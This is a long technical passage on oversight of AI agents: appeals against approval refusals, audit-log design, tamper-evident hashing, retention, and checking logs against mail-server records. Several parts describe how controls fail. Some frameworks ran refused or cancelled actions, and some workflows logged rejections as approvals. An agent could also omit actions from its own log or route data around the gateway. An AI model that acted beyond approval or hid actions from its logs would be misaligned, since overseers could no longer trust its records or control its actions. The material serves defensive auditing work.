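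In the United States, a refused applicant has no general right to make a lender reconsider, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act provides a way to correct the data in the applicant's credit report. When an applicant disputes an item in the free report that follows a refusal, the credit bureau must pass the dispute to the company that supplied the item, usually within five business days, and finish its investigation within 30 days. The bureau can take 15 more days if the applicant sends further information during the investigation.

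The bureau must correct or delete an item that it finds inaccurate or incomplete, or that it can't verify. If the bureau leaves the item unchanged, the applicant can add a short statement to the file. The bureau may restore a deleted item only if the company that supplied it certifies that it is complete and accurate, and the bureau must then tell the applicant.

The largest public study of errors in these files is old but still informative. For a 2012 report to Congress, the Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 people review their credit reports with trained help. The table shows how many found errors and how their disputes turned out.

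| Result | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Found and disputed a possible error that could matter to their credit | 26% |
| Had at least one report changed after the dispute | 21% |
| Had a credit score change as a result | 13% |
| Moved into a better risk category, which could mean cheaper credit | 5% |

About four in five of those who disputed something got at least one change. This high rate overstates how often people got everything they wanted, because a bureau could correct one item and leave another. It may also overstate how often the files were wrong, since a bureau has to delete an accurate item if nobody verifies it. Unaided applicants might have found fewer errors or disputed weaker ones.

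The commission later contacted 121 participants whose disputes had not been fully resolved, and 37 now accepted that the disputed information was correct. The other 84 still thought that at least some of it was wrong, but half of them planned to give up. An operator therefore can't infer from a lack of complaints that its refusals are correct. An office manager whose email is blocked has even less reason to persist, since it is often quicker to send the file by hand.

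Another weakness is how bureaus investigate disputes. The CFPB reported in 2012 that bureaus passed about 85% of disputed items to the companies that had supplied the data. Such a company may just recheck the same faulty record and confirm it. The equivalent mistake with an agent would be to check an out-of-date contact list against itself, when a person could telephone the accountant.

A corrected file doesn't reopen the application either. If the two late payments on Ruth Alvarez's report belonged to someone else, the bureau would have to remove them, but Lakeside would not owe her a new decision. She would have to apply again, and the truck's age and her four months in the job might still keep her score below 200. In the Federal Trade Commission's figures, too, most of the people whose reports changed did not move into a better risk category.

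### An appeal path for agent refusals

United States law concentrates on correcting the data, while the European directive concentrates on reviewing the decision. An operator needs both, and it also has to correct faulty rules, which neither procedure does directly. A refusal could go through four steps:

1. The agent proposes a narrower action. The approver judges it as a new request, and the software links it to the original refusal.
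2. If no narrower action would do the job, the user can ask a person to review the refusal. The action stays blocked until that person answers.
3. The reviewer records the outcome, the evidence for it and exactly what it permits.
4. If the refusal was a mistake, the operator corrects the rule, data or model that caused it, and reruns the original request to check that the correction works.

Most refusals should be resolved at the first step. The accountant needed only the quarter's figures, so the redacted copy was enough and nobody had to appeal.

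Suppose a month later the accountant has to pay refunds to customers and needs their account numbers, so a redacted copy won't help. The office manager asks for a review and attaches the contract that allows the accountant to receive bank details. The agent can prepare the paperwork, but the request should come from the office manager through a channel the agent doesn't control. Otherwise a hijacked agent could appeal every refusal until someone gave in.

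The office manager shouldn't decide the appeal either, because she wants the errand done, and the customers would bear the loss if the accountant's address turned out to be false. The reviewer should be someone responsible for customer data who can open the file and confirm the contract independently. When a credit bureau can't verify a disputed item in time, it deletes the item, which benefits the applicant. When a reviewer can't verify an agent's request, the refusal should stand if the harm would fall on outsiders. The operator should still set a deadline, so that a reviewer can't refuse by never answering.

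The reviewer also has to distinguish an error from an exception. If the approver never saw a contract that clearly allowed the transfer, the refusal was an error and the approver needs access to such contracts. If the company normally forbids the transfer but permits it once in an emergency, the approver was right to refuse and the rule should stay as it is. An operator that recorded both as "overturned" would overstate its error rate and might loosen a good rule.

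The permission should be narrow. For the refunds, it could cover one column of one file, sent once to one address. An operator should also be able to withdraw a mistaken permission before the agent uses it again. Under the European directive, a lender generally can't cancel a loan to the borrower's detriment on the grounds that it assessed the borrower's creditworthiness incorrectly. An operator should not copy that rule here, because it protects people who have relied on the loan, and an agent has no such interest.

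When the operator corrects the cause, it should look for other decisions that the same fault affected. A wrong entry in the contact list may have blocked several employees, most of whom never complained. If the operator loosens a rule, it should rerun requests that it knows were correctly refused and check whether any would now be approved. It also has to prevent the error from returning, for instance when the contact list next copies entries from an older database. The credit rule on deleted items addresses the same problem.

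### When appeals do more harm than good

In the earlier example of 100,000 reviewed actions, wrongly overturning about five of the 83 correct refusals could outweigh the benefit of correcting all 400 mistaken ones. The risk is smaller if a person reviews only the refusals that users contest. Suppose users appeal against 200 of the mistaken refusals and five of the correct ones, because they usually know when a request was legitimate. Let s be the share of those mistaken refusals that the reviewer reverses and r the share of those correct refusals that the reviewer also reverses. With c as the cost of blocking a harmless action and H as the damage from a harmful one, the reviews do more good than harm only when

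$$200\,s\,c > 5\,r\,H.$$

If H is a hundred times c, r has to be less than 40% of s, compared with about 5% if the person reviewed all 483 refusals. These numbers are invented, and real users may be much worse at choosing which refusals to appeal. But the example shows why an operator should make it easy for users to appeal without automatically sending every refusal to a person. For the most damaging actions, where H could be thousands of times c, the operator could require two people to agree before reversing a refusal.

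### Whether to notify the people affected

The customers in the spreadsheet are in a position somewhat like that of CK, who dealt with the phone company but was assessed by a separate firm using her data. There are good reasons to tell such people what happened. A customer may know something the company doesn't, such as that she withdrew her permission to share her details. Telling customers is also one of the few ways to expose a wrongful approval, because the office manager got what she asked for and only the customers would object.

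The main argument against notifying everyone is the number of letters it would take. Suppose that one in ten of the 483 refusals concerned a file on 412 customers. The company would send almost 20,000 letters about emails that were never sent, and most of the refusals that led to those letters would have been mistakes. Customers might be alarmed for no reason, and later ignore a letter about a real leak. To write to them, the company would also have to extract their contact details from files it was trying to keep private. The letters also wouldn't cover the worst cases, because the company can't notify anyone about a harmful approval it hasn't discovered.

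An operator should decide whom to notify based on what happened to the person, not on whether the approver allowed the action. When an approved action exposes someone's data or causes another serious harm, the operator should tell that person as soon as it finds out. The GDPR already requires this for breaches of personal data that are likely to create a high risk for the people concerned. The operator should also notify anyone who was denied a payment or service because the approver refused an action, since that person lost something, much like a rejected applicant for credit. It doesn't need to notify anyone about a refusal that only kept data inside the company.

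For other actions, the operator can answer when people ask. A customer could ask whether an agent had sent her bank details outside the company and, if so, to whom and on what authority. The answer would cover her own data but not the rest of the file or the approver's rules. If she disagreed with the transfer, she could take her objection to the second step of the appeal path, where a person would review the approval as they would a refusal. This relies on people to ask, and they may not know that the company uses agents, so the company should tell them in the privacy notice it already gives them.

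## Writing and keeping the log entry

A customer may ask whether an agent sent her bank details outside the company a year ago. Since then, the company may have changed its policy, the supplier may have replaced the reviewing model, and the office manager may have left. The company can still give a reliable answer if its software recorded the decision in enough detail and nobody has since altered or deleted the entry.

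### The fields of a full record

The table lists the fields for decisions that warrant more than a minimal entry.

| Field | What it later lets someone establish |
|---|---|
| Delegation: the person who set the task, the agent, and any agents in between | On whose authority the agent acted, and whether it went beyond that authority |
| Exact action: tool, arguments, target and file version | What the approver was judging |
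| Inputs the approver received, and important ones it did not | Whether the stated reason has any basis in those inputs, and whether something was missing |
| Versions of the rules, model and instructions | Which other decisions the same fault may have affected |
| Decision, with the result of each stage | Which rule, model or person decided |
| Reason, and how the software obtained it | How much trust the reason deserves |
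| Times of the proposal and the decision | Whether the decision came before the action, and what policy was in force |
| Link to the effect | Whether an approved action ran, and whether it ran unchanged |
| Hash and signature | Whether anyone has altered the entry |

The delegation field matters most when one agent hands work to another. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that an entry should name everyone in the chain, because each may have passed on only part of its authority. The last agent may do only what every party in the chain may do:

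$$K^* = K_0 \cap K_1 \cap \dots \cap K_n$$

Here K₀ is the set of permissions held by the person who set the task, K₁ is the first agent's set, and so on. Each set excludes expired permissions. Suppose the office manager may read customer files, send email and issue refunds. She gives the agent the first two permissions, and the agent gives a helper agent only the permission to send email. If the helper issues a refund, an auditor needs all three sets to find where the control failed.

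The exact action is hard to record because the same request can take several forms. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a control system that rewrites every proposed call in a standard form before evaluating it. In one example, three email requests differ in the order of their fields, and one also has a stray space and an empty field. All three are identical after rewriting, so the same rule applies to each. An operator should still keep the original call, since a faulty rewrite could drop something important.

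When a person approves an action, the entry should include a permission that others can verify, not just a record of a click. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, would not let an agent rely only on a confirmation on its own screen. The system that controls access has to issue the permission, because a hijacked agent could otherwise report a click that never happened.

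### Two entries for the accountant's email

In these invented entries, a language model reviews any email that the company's fixed rules don't settle. The hashes, explained below, are shortened.

| Field | Refusal | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 1041 | 1042, follows refusal 1041 |
| Delegation | Office manager, logged in as employee 17; office agent, allowed to send email until 18:00 | The same |
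| User's request | "Send the quarter's figures to our accountant." | The same |
| Exact action | Send email to Ortega Accounting with customers.xlsx (file hash 7be1…) | Send email to Ortega Accounting with figures_q3.xlsx (file hash c40a…) |
| Inputs received | Request, proposed call, whole attachment, contact list of 2 October | The same sources, with the new attachment |
| Important inputs not received | Company contracts | Company contracts |
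| Versions | Data policy 12; reviewer model R-4; instructions 7 | The same |
| Result of each stage | Fixed rules: no match. Reviewer: refuse | Fixed rules: no match. Reviewer: approve |
| Decision | Refused | Approved once, for this file and address, until 09:30 |
| Reason code and pointer | Bank details; column F, 412 rows | Within the request; "the quarter's figures" |
| Reviewer's own words | "Account numbers would leave the company. The request does not mention them." | "The file contains quarterly totals and no customer data." |
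| How obtained | Reviewer wrote it with the decision; no rerun yet | Reviewer wrote it with the decision; no rerun yet |
| Notice to the agent | "The attachment contains bank account numbers. A copy without them may be acceptable." | "Approved for one use." |
| Times, 5 October 2026 | Proposed 09:14:07, decided 09:14:09 | Proposed 09:15:31, decided 09:15:33 |
| Link to the effect | Call 88213; no effect expected | Call 88214; result to follow in a new entry |
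| Hash of previous entry | 58d0… | a91c… |
| Signature | Approver's key 3 | Approver's key 3 |

Neither entry contains a bank account number. The refusal refers to column F of the spreadsheet, which the company can store separately and delete sooner. The approval is as detailed as the refusal because sending an email is irreversible.

The result of call 88214 goes in a later entry because the software has already signed entry 1042. Tallam likewise treats a sealed record as permanent and puts any correction in a new record that refers to the old one. If a rerun in November shows that the reviewer would have refused the spreadsheet even without column F, entry 1041 stays unchanged and the test goes in a new entry.

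The software should save the approval before it lets the agent send the email. The signed authorisation system that Uchibeke tested writes the log after returning its decision, so the agent doesn't have to wait the 9 milliseconds or so that writing takes. But a crash before the entry is saved could leave an action with no record. For an irreversible action, avoiding that risk is worth the short delay.

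### Why a reason reconstructed later is weaker

If the company had kept only the email tool's own log, the record would show only that a message went out. According to Fatmi, a log like this cannot show whether an action ran because a policy permitted it, because no policy covered it, because a person approved it, or because the check failed. An investigator could propose any of these reasons, and the log would be consistent with all of them.

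With fixed rules, an operator that has kept the exact inputs and the policy version can recover the reason for a decision later, because the same rules applied to the same facts give the same answer. This doesn't work reliably with a language model. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) explains that models run by a supplier can give different outputs for identical inputs, even at settings meant to remove randomness. Rounding varies with the other requests the hardware is processing, large models may send the same text through different internal components, and suppliers change their systems without notice.

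Someone who reconstructs the reason for a decision also knows how things turned out. After a leak, an employee might find a contract that would have justified sending the file and sincerely believe it was the reason, even though the approver never received the contract. Regulation B's comments bar a loan officer from citing an employment history the officer never looked at, but an examiner can enforce that rule only with a record of what the officer saw.

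A reason stored at the time of the decision can also be false, but the reviewer committed to it before anyone knew which answer would be convenient, and an auditor can test it against the inputs stored with it.

### What the published designs record

Fatmi's log stores a sequence number, a hash of the action, the policy version, a hash of the relevant system state, the decision, the time, and the hash of the previous entry. It excludes everything that happens after the decision. The format is compact and exposes little customer data, but it has no field for the reason. To recover the reason, an auditor has to run the decision again using the original action and state, which can't be reconstructed from their hashes. The format therefore suits fixed rules much better than language models.

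Tallam's record is closer to the sample entries. It includes the whole delegation chain, the decision, the policy clauses behind it, links to related records, and a report from each system that had to carry out the decision. But it has no field for the state of the session, which Tallam's approver can take into account. For example, a rule might forbid outside email once an agent has read a confidential file. An auditor could not reproduce a refusal under that rule without knowing what the agent had already read.

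Uchibeke's system signs each decision and attaches a reason code. A refusal also comes with a sentence such as "Amount $500 exceeds max_per_tx limit of $100". The codes make refusals easy to count. Of 2,419 refusals in Uchibeke's public contest, 1,453 involved an ability the agent had not been given, and 173 were malformed requests the system could not evaluate. However, the system stops checking at the first rule the action breaks. If the $500 payment was also going to a forbidden recipient, the entry could omit that, and raising the limit would only lead to another refusal.

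Kadaboina's design, Pramana, breaks a decision into claims that someone else can check. In an insurance example, one claim gives the applicant's credit score and points to the record it came from. A second names the pricing rule and the facts that satisfied it, and a third quotes the written policy and stores a hash of its text. An examiner can fetch the record, apply the rule and confirm the quotation. Kadaboina proposes the same treatment for each reason in a lender's adverse action notice.

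For the accountant's email, an operator could use this method to confirm that column F held account numbers and that the policy restricted them, but would still need the rerun test to check whether the reviewer refused because of them.

Other documents specify what to record but not in what format. The 2026 Singapore Consensus guidance on managing agents asks developers to include rejected plans in the agent's recorded reasoning. It also makes whoever coordinates several agents responsible for keeping their records consistent.

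Kasselman and colleagues require logs that are durable and show tampering. Munoz (2026), in *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions*, lists the minimum contents under their July 2026 text:

- the agent's verified identity
- the user or system it acts for, if any
- the tool or resource
- the action requested and the decision
- the time and an identifier for the request
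- any security or risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of permission, and its cause

The list omits the policy version and any reason other than the risk assessment. A company could meet this minimum with an entry that is no more informative to the office manager than "blocked by policy".

Munoz proposes a signed permit for each decision and a second record when the request goes out. Each contains a hash of the request, so if the hashes differ, the request changed in between. The hash covers the body of a web request but not its destination, so the same body sent to a different web address could still match. Munoz suggests adding a signature over the whole request, which the existing software does not yet do. Another IETF draft proposes that separate systems each write audit records and pass along enough context to link the user's intent, the delegation, the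 authorisation and the action.

| Design | What has been built or tested | What remains a proposal or untested |
|---|---|---|
| Tallam | Core software, tested on thousands of generated cases | Use with a real agent and real enforcement systems |
| Fatmi | Prototype benchmarked on one computer; recording a decision took a median of 0.71 milliseconds | Use by outside organisations |
| Uchibeke | 4,437 decisions in a public contest run by Uchibeke's own company | Delegation between agents; referral to a person |
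| Kadaboina | Automated check of 38,563 possible states and 84 software tests, with no failures | Any trial in lending or another regulated field |
| Singapore guidance | Individual companies use some of the practices | A common format |
| Kasselman and colleagues | Builds on existing identity standards | The draft itself, which is not yet a standard |
| Munoz | Partial implementation by Munoz's company | Recording the user behind the agent; signing the whole request |

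The IETF working group on software identity has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, which draft-ietf-wimse-aims replaced in September 2026. The group will now work on the text, which may still change a good deal.

These tests mostly show that the software is fast and follows its own specification. None of them measured whether an investigator could use the records to find out why a decision went wrong. The FCA did show readers comparable information in its experiment on credit explanations, but nobody has published an equivalent experiment for agent logs.

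### Hash chains and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from any piece of data. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters whether the input is one word or a whole spreadsheet. The same input always gives the same hash, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

A hash chain uses these fingerprints to tie each entry to the one before it:

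$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})$$

Here eᵢ is the content of entry i, hᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the previous entry, and H is the hash method. For the two sample entries, it works like this:

1. The software completes entry 1041, which includes the hash of entry 1040.
2. It calculates the hash of entry 1041, which comes out as a91c….
3. It copies a91c… into entry 1042 and then calculates that entry's hash.
4. An auditor later recalculates every hash and compares it with the copy in the next entry.

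If someone changes "Refused" to "Approved" in entry 1041, its hash will no longer be a91c…, and the auditor will see the mismatch. Deleting entry 1041 also leaves entry 1042 referring to a missing entry. But a person who controls the whole log can change entry 1041 and recalculate its hash and every later one, leaving no mismatch for the auditor to find.

Signatures make it much harder to rewrite a log entry undetected. The approver holds a private key, a secret number that it uses to calculate a signature for each entry. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but someone who breaks into the log's storage without the private key can't produce a valid signature for a rewritten entry. The private key therefore has to be inaccessible to both the agent and the people who manage the log.

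Neither method reveals that someone has removed the newest entries, because no later entry refers to them. Tallam measured this by deleting one entry at random from each of 2,000 test logs. The chain alone revealed 88.2% of the deletions, and every deletion it missed was of the last entry. When the software also periodically issued a signed statement of the latest hash, the auditor could detect every deletion.

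The 88.2% detection rate depends on the length of the logs. A random deletion hits the last of n entries with probability 1/n, so a failure rate of 11.8% implies short logs, typically of about eight or nine entries. In a log of 10,000 entries, a random deletion would escape detection only 0.01% of the time. But someone hiding a mistake does not delete at random, and an employee who acts within minutes may well remove the last entry. An operator can send the latest hash to an outside auditor every few minutes, so that only entries added since the last message are exposed.

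| What someone does | Signatures alone | Chain alone | Both, with the latest hash held outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alters one entry | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Alters an entry and recalculates the later hashes | Detected | Missed | Detected |
| Deletes an entry from the middle | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Deletes the last entry | Missed | Missed | Detected once the outside copy covers it |
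| Writes a false reason in the first place | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The table applies only if the private key is safe. A thief who has the key can sign false entries, although the outside copies would still expose changes to old ones. The last row shows a more basic limit, which is that these methods protect an entry's integrity once the software has written it but don't check whether the entry is true. They also can't reveal an action that was never logged. Finding one requires comparing the log with outside records.

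### What credit law and the AI Act require

Section 1002.12 of Regulation B requires a lender to keep a consumer's application, the information it used, and the notice and reasons for 25 months after it notifies the applicant of its decision. For most business credit, the period is 12 months. For companies with revenue above $1 million, it is 60 days, but it becomes 12 months if the company asks in writing within those 60 days for the reasons or for the lender to keep the records.

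A lender must keep the records longer if it has actual notice that an enforcement agency is investigating it for a violation or has begun proceedings against it, or if it receives formal notice of a private lawsuit under the Act. It must then keep them until the matter is finally resolved, unless the agency or court allows it to stop sooner.

This extension doesn't help if the lender has already destroyed the file. Lakeside refused Ruth Alvarez's loan in a letter dated September 21, 2026, so it could discard the records after October 21, 2028. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives applicants five years to sue, so she could sue until September 2031. If she sued in 2030, Lakeside might lawfully have no record of why it turned her down.

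The official comments on the section let a lender whose system decides mechanically keep just the data that someone entered into it, without the rest of the paper application. That is a sound rule for the approver's inputs, though an agent's record should also name important sources that the approver lacked. The comments also let a lender go without a paper copy of a notice if its system can promptly regenerate all the pertinent information. An operator should not rely on regenerating a language model's rationale, since the model might produce a different one.

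Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and significant changes to the system, and monitor how it performs in use. The Act lists required fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, and it does not require a reason for each decision.

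Under the EU AI Act, companies that provide high-risk systems (Article 19) and companies that use them (Article 26) must keep the automatically generated logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

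The 2026 amendments postponed these duties too, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that assessed loan applications would probably count as high-risk, but an office agent that emails an accountant probably would not.

### How long an operator should keep its records

Long retention helps people who discover a harm late, such as a customer whose account is emptied by a criminal eight months after a leak. If logs were kept for only six months, they would no longer show who approved the transfer that caused the leak. The main argument against long retention is again privacy. A stolen log would also show an attacker which requests got through.

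The company's lawyers may also want a short retention period because the other side in a lawsuit can often demand the log, and an entry showing that the reviewer noticed the bank details and approved the email anyway would be damaging. But without the log, the company can't prove that a contract allowed the transfer, and a court may penalise the company for deleting evidence after it learned of a claim. It is safer to set a deletion schedule in advance and apply it to favourable and unfavourable entries alike.

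An operator can keep different parts of a record for different lengths of time. The periods in this table are examples, and an operator should first check which laws apply to its own records.

| Part of the record | Example period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attachments and other sensitive inputs | 90 days | Allows reruns and early complaints |
| The rest of the full entry | 25 months | Matches the rule for consumer credit |
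| Minimal entry and hashes | 5 years | Supports error counts, and shows whether a copy kept elsewhere is genuine |
| Rules, instructions, model versions and public keys | As long as any entry refers to them | Nobody can interpret or verify the entries without them |
| Anything relevant to a complaint, investigation or lawsuit | Until it is resolved | Prevents routine deletion from destroying evidence |

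Suppose the company's agents produce the 14,400 full records from the earlier example every month. If the company kept everything for 25 months, a thief could take 360,000 records with their attachments. Under this schedule, the thief would get attachments for about 43,200 records, or 12% of them. But the company can't rerun a disputed decision from last year unless someone complained in time.

Deletion can also break a hash chain, because an auditor can't recalculate the hash of an entry that no longer exists. Tallam suggests either keeping enough hashes to verify what remains or accepting a date before which nobody can check the chain. A simpler method is to put only the hash of each attachment in the entry, as in the two samples. The company can then delete the spreadsheet without changing the chain.

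Hashing alone does not hide short or predictable data. Kasselman and colleagues recommend logging a hash in place of an access token, a long random code that lets software into a service, which works because nobody can guess the code. An eight-digit bank account number has only 100 million possible values, and an ordinary computer can hash them all within minutes to find the match. If an operator must record a hash of something so short, it should add a long random number to the data before hashing, store that number with the original data, and delete both together.

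If a company buys its approver from a supplier and a customer sues, the company may save only the log entry by stopping deletion on its own computers. The supplier may still be deleting the exact text that the model received. The contract should therefore require the supplier to suspend deletion as soon as the company asks.

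## Checking the log against what the agent did

Entries 1041 and 1042 could both be signed, unaltered and true, and the customers' bank details could still have left the company. The approver only decides; other software has to stop the refused call and run the approved one, and it can fail at either. An auditor therefore has to compare the log with separate evidence of what happened, such as the mail server's record of deliveries.

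| Log entry | Mail server's record | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | No delivery | The refusal worked |
| Refused | Delivery | The software ignored the refusal, or someone sent the file another way |
| Approved | Matching delivery | The approval worked |
| Approved | No delivery | The agent or its software dropped the task |
| Approved | Delivery with another attachment or recipient | The call changed after the approval |
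| None | Delivery | The email bypassed the approver, or the log lost an entry |

### Models that were told yes or no

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, looked for such mismatches in models, in automated workflows and in agent frameworks, the software that pauses a model for approval and restarts it afterwards. They kept separate counts of refused actions that ran and approved actions that didn't finish. Both counts are necessary because an agent could avoid running refused actions by doing nothing, or finish every approved action by carrying out all actions, including the refused ones.

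The researchers tested three models on simulated customer service tasks at an online shop, such as cancelling orders and changing addresses, with 100 cases per model. They ran each case twice from the same starting point, once with an approval and once with a refusal, and took the result from the shop's records rather than from the agent's report.

| Model | Approved tasks finished | Refused actions carried out |
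|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The seven unfinished tasks had different causes. In one, GPT-6.1-Sol confused the address on the customer's profile with the address on the order. In another, it made one of two approved cancellations and then asked again about the second. In at least one, the model was arguably right not to finish, because it had found a price difference and sought the customer's agreement before going ahead.

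The models left 68 of 3,300 further approved runs unfinished, or about 2%. They finished all 450 runs in which the prompt included a running list of what the person had approved and what remained to be done. That comparison covered only 30 tasks per model, and the differences could be due to chance, but such a list is easy to add.

### Frameworks that lost or misapplied the decision

Frameworks caused much larger losses. CrewAI dropped 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause, although it blocked all 672 refused actions. The fault occurred when the workflow paused where parallel steps met or where it chose its next branch. CrewAI saved the approval, but after restarting it no longer treated the approved step as pending. After Deng and colleagues fixed this, all 672 approved actions ran.

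Google's Agent Development Kit had a narrower problem. When a person approved two cancellations in one combined reply, the kit carried out only one of them, in all three tasks and with all three models. It carried out both when the approvals arrived separately. After a combined reply, a log of decisions would therefore show an approval for a cancellation that never happened.

The Agno framework made the more dangerous mistake of acting on approvals that no longer applied. In one banking test, a person approved a transfer on condition that enough money stayed in reserve. Another payment then used up the reserve, and Agno still made the transfer. In a second test, the person canceled one transfer and approved another, but Agno made the canceled transfer before it processed the message. Each failure occurred in all four relevant runs with every model. So the models' clean record on refusals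 doesn't mean the whole system will follow a person's changed instructions.

The approval for the redacted spreadsheet covered one file and one address until 09:30. Those limits protect people only if the software checks them again just before it sends the email.

### Workflows that ran after a rejection

n8n is a program for connecting applications into automated workflows, which its users often publish for others to copy. Deng and colleagues selected 100 public workflows with approval steps. After they excluded those they could not run to the end or compare fairly, 59 remained. A rejection stopped the action in 55 of them.

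The other four workflows went ahead with the action after a rejection. Three never checked the person's answer, so they still sent a reply to a customer, queued a video or published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch recorded the status as "Approved". All four contained an approval step, so an auditor who checked only for that step would have passed them.

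The researchers chose cases that were likely to expose problems, so none of these figures estimates how often failures occur in ordinary use. The 672 CrewAI approvals also came from just 42 proposed actions, repeated under different conditions, so the 50% loss describes a fault in one version of CrewAI rather than a typical user's experience. For the workflows, four failures in 59 would be compatible with a rate anywhere from about 3% to 16% even if the 59 were a random sample, which they weren't. The study is stronger evidence about causes, because the researchers could often make a failure disappear by changing one thing.

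### Making a claim that records can settle

A company might tell its customers that "a person approves every external email". Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that an auditor can't check this sentence as it stands. To make it auditable, somebody has to fix four things before anyone sees the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the matter and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For a claim that every action met a policy, the possible verdicts are:

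- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one action covered by the claim broke the policy. If the violation is a missing permission, the record that should contain the permission must be complete.
- **Supported:** the evidence shows that the records captured every action covered by the claim, and that each one met the policy.
- **Undecidable:** the evidence establishes neither. The auditor then names the record that is missing.

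In Zhao's invented case, a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them. The restated claim is that every external email with an attachment that the agent sent in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Before such an email goes out, the policy requires a signed-in person to approve a permission that names the recipient and gives the attachment's hash. The agent writes one of the three relevant logs. The authorisation server, which issues permissions, and the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, each write one of the other two.

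The restated claim is narrower than the original sentence. One permission can cover several documents for the same recipient, which should reduce approval fatigue. But the claim doesn't cover emails without attachments, so an agent could paste bank account numbers into the body of a message without changing the verdict. A customer who hears only that an auditor "supported" the claim would not know this.

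### Five states of evidence

| State | What the auditor has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's configuration, which lets it email any address and includes an approval step | The claim is undecidable |
| B | Three logs that agree on one email's recipient and attachment, with a permission approved before sending | That email met the policy |
| C | A delivered email with a click in the agent's own chat window, but no permission in the authorisation server's complete log | The claim is contradicted |
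| D | An email with no permission in any surviving record, and an authorisation log that lost the relevant hour | That email is undecidable |
| E | A signed agent log that lists three emails, and a gateway log that lists four | The fourth email is undecidable |

The configuration in state A shows what the agent could do in March but not what it did. State B is good evidence about one email, because three separate systems recorded the same details. The auditor would need similar evidence for every other email that month before calling the claim supported.

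State C alone contradicts the claim, no matter how many other emails were in order. The agent's own software recorded the click, but policy P-7 requires a permission from the authorisation server. The user may still have wanted to send the email, and may have clicked in good faith on the only button available.

In state D, the missing permission may have been in the lost hour of the log, so the auditor should not report a violation. The auditor should report the loss as a separate fault. Otherwise an operator could be better off losing a log than keeping one that contradicts its claim.

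In state E, the agent may have sent the fourth email without logging it, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same mail account. An operator can largely rule out the last possibility by giving each agent its own account.

### Why the agent's own log is not enough

Zhao derives three conditions for a "supported" verdict, one of which is coverage by a record that the agent does not write. Suppose an agent sends two approved emails and a third without approval, but leaves the third out of its log. The log would be identical if the agent had sent only the first two. The claim that it sent only approved emails is false in the first case and true in the second, so no method that reads only this log can safely return "supported". A mail gateway's log can show whether the third email was sent.

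An independent record must also tie the approval to the action's arguments by showing that a person approved this recipient and this attachment. Otherwise, permission to send the redacted figures could be mistaken for permission to send the customer spreadsheet. Even a precise permission doesn't show that the person understood what was in the file.

The remaining condition is that the auditor tests completeness separately from integrity, because signatures and hash chains can't reveal an action that was never logged. Zhao cites an experiment in which a hash chain over an agent framework's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and false entries, while a log kept outside the framework flagged all of them.

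These conditions are necessary but may not be sufficient. The proofs assume that the independent record is accurate and that the team running the agent can't change it. In a small company, one administrator may run both the agent and the mail server, so a log held by an outside email provider would be better evidence. The agent must also be unable to bypass the gateway. An agent with a web browser could upload the spreadsheet to a public site without leaving a record on the mail server. Zhao has not yet tested the method on real or simulated audits.

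To apply it, the company would match its records in both directions. It would look for a delivery after each approval in the approver's log, which would expose the kind of loss that occurred in CrewAI. It would also look for an approval behind each delivery in the mail server's records, which would expose emails sent after a refusal or without any decision. The mail server needs to keep only the sender, recipient, time and attachment hash for this, so its records need not duplicate the customers' data.

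### How many actions to check

Software can check every delivery against the approvals, so the company doesn't need to sample for that. It needs a sample when a person has to judge each case, for example to decide whether the office manager's request covered the file that the agent sent.

Suppose the auditor checks n actions at random and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

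$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives the rule used earlier for random samples of approvals:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A hundred clean checks therefore support a rate below about 3%, and supporting a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. Deng and colleagues used a more cautious formula, which gives an upper limit of 3.7% for each model that carried out none of 100 refused actions.

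The auditor needs more checks if the sample contains any failures.

| Failures found | 95% upper limit | Checks needed to support a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.75/n | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |

The auditor should choose the sample size in advance. Someone who keeps adding checks until the result looks good will eventually pass some systems that should fail. A good system can also fail the test by chance. If its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the target, 3,000 checks still have a 26% chance of finding at least one failure.

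At three minutes each, 3,000 checks take 150 hours. The calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every failure, but at best 51% of people in the Financial Conduct Authority's experiment challenged a refusal that ignored an important fact. Reviewers who caught failures at that rate would need about 5,900 checks to support the same limit.

The auditor should sample deliveries from the mail server's records, because an email missing from the agent's log can never appear in a sample from that log. A random sample can also miss a fault that affects only an unusual route. If 1% of approvals arrive in combined replies, 3,000 random checks will include only about 30 of them, and finding no failures in those 30 is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10% on that route.

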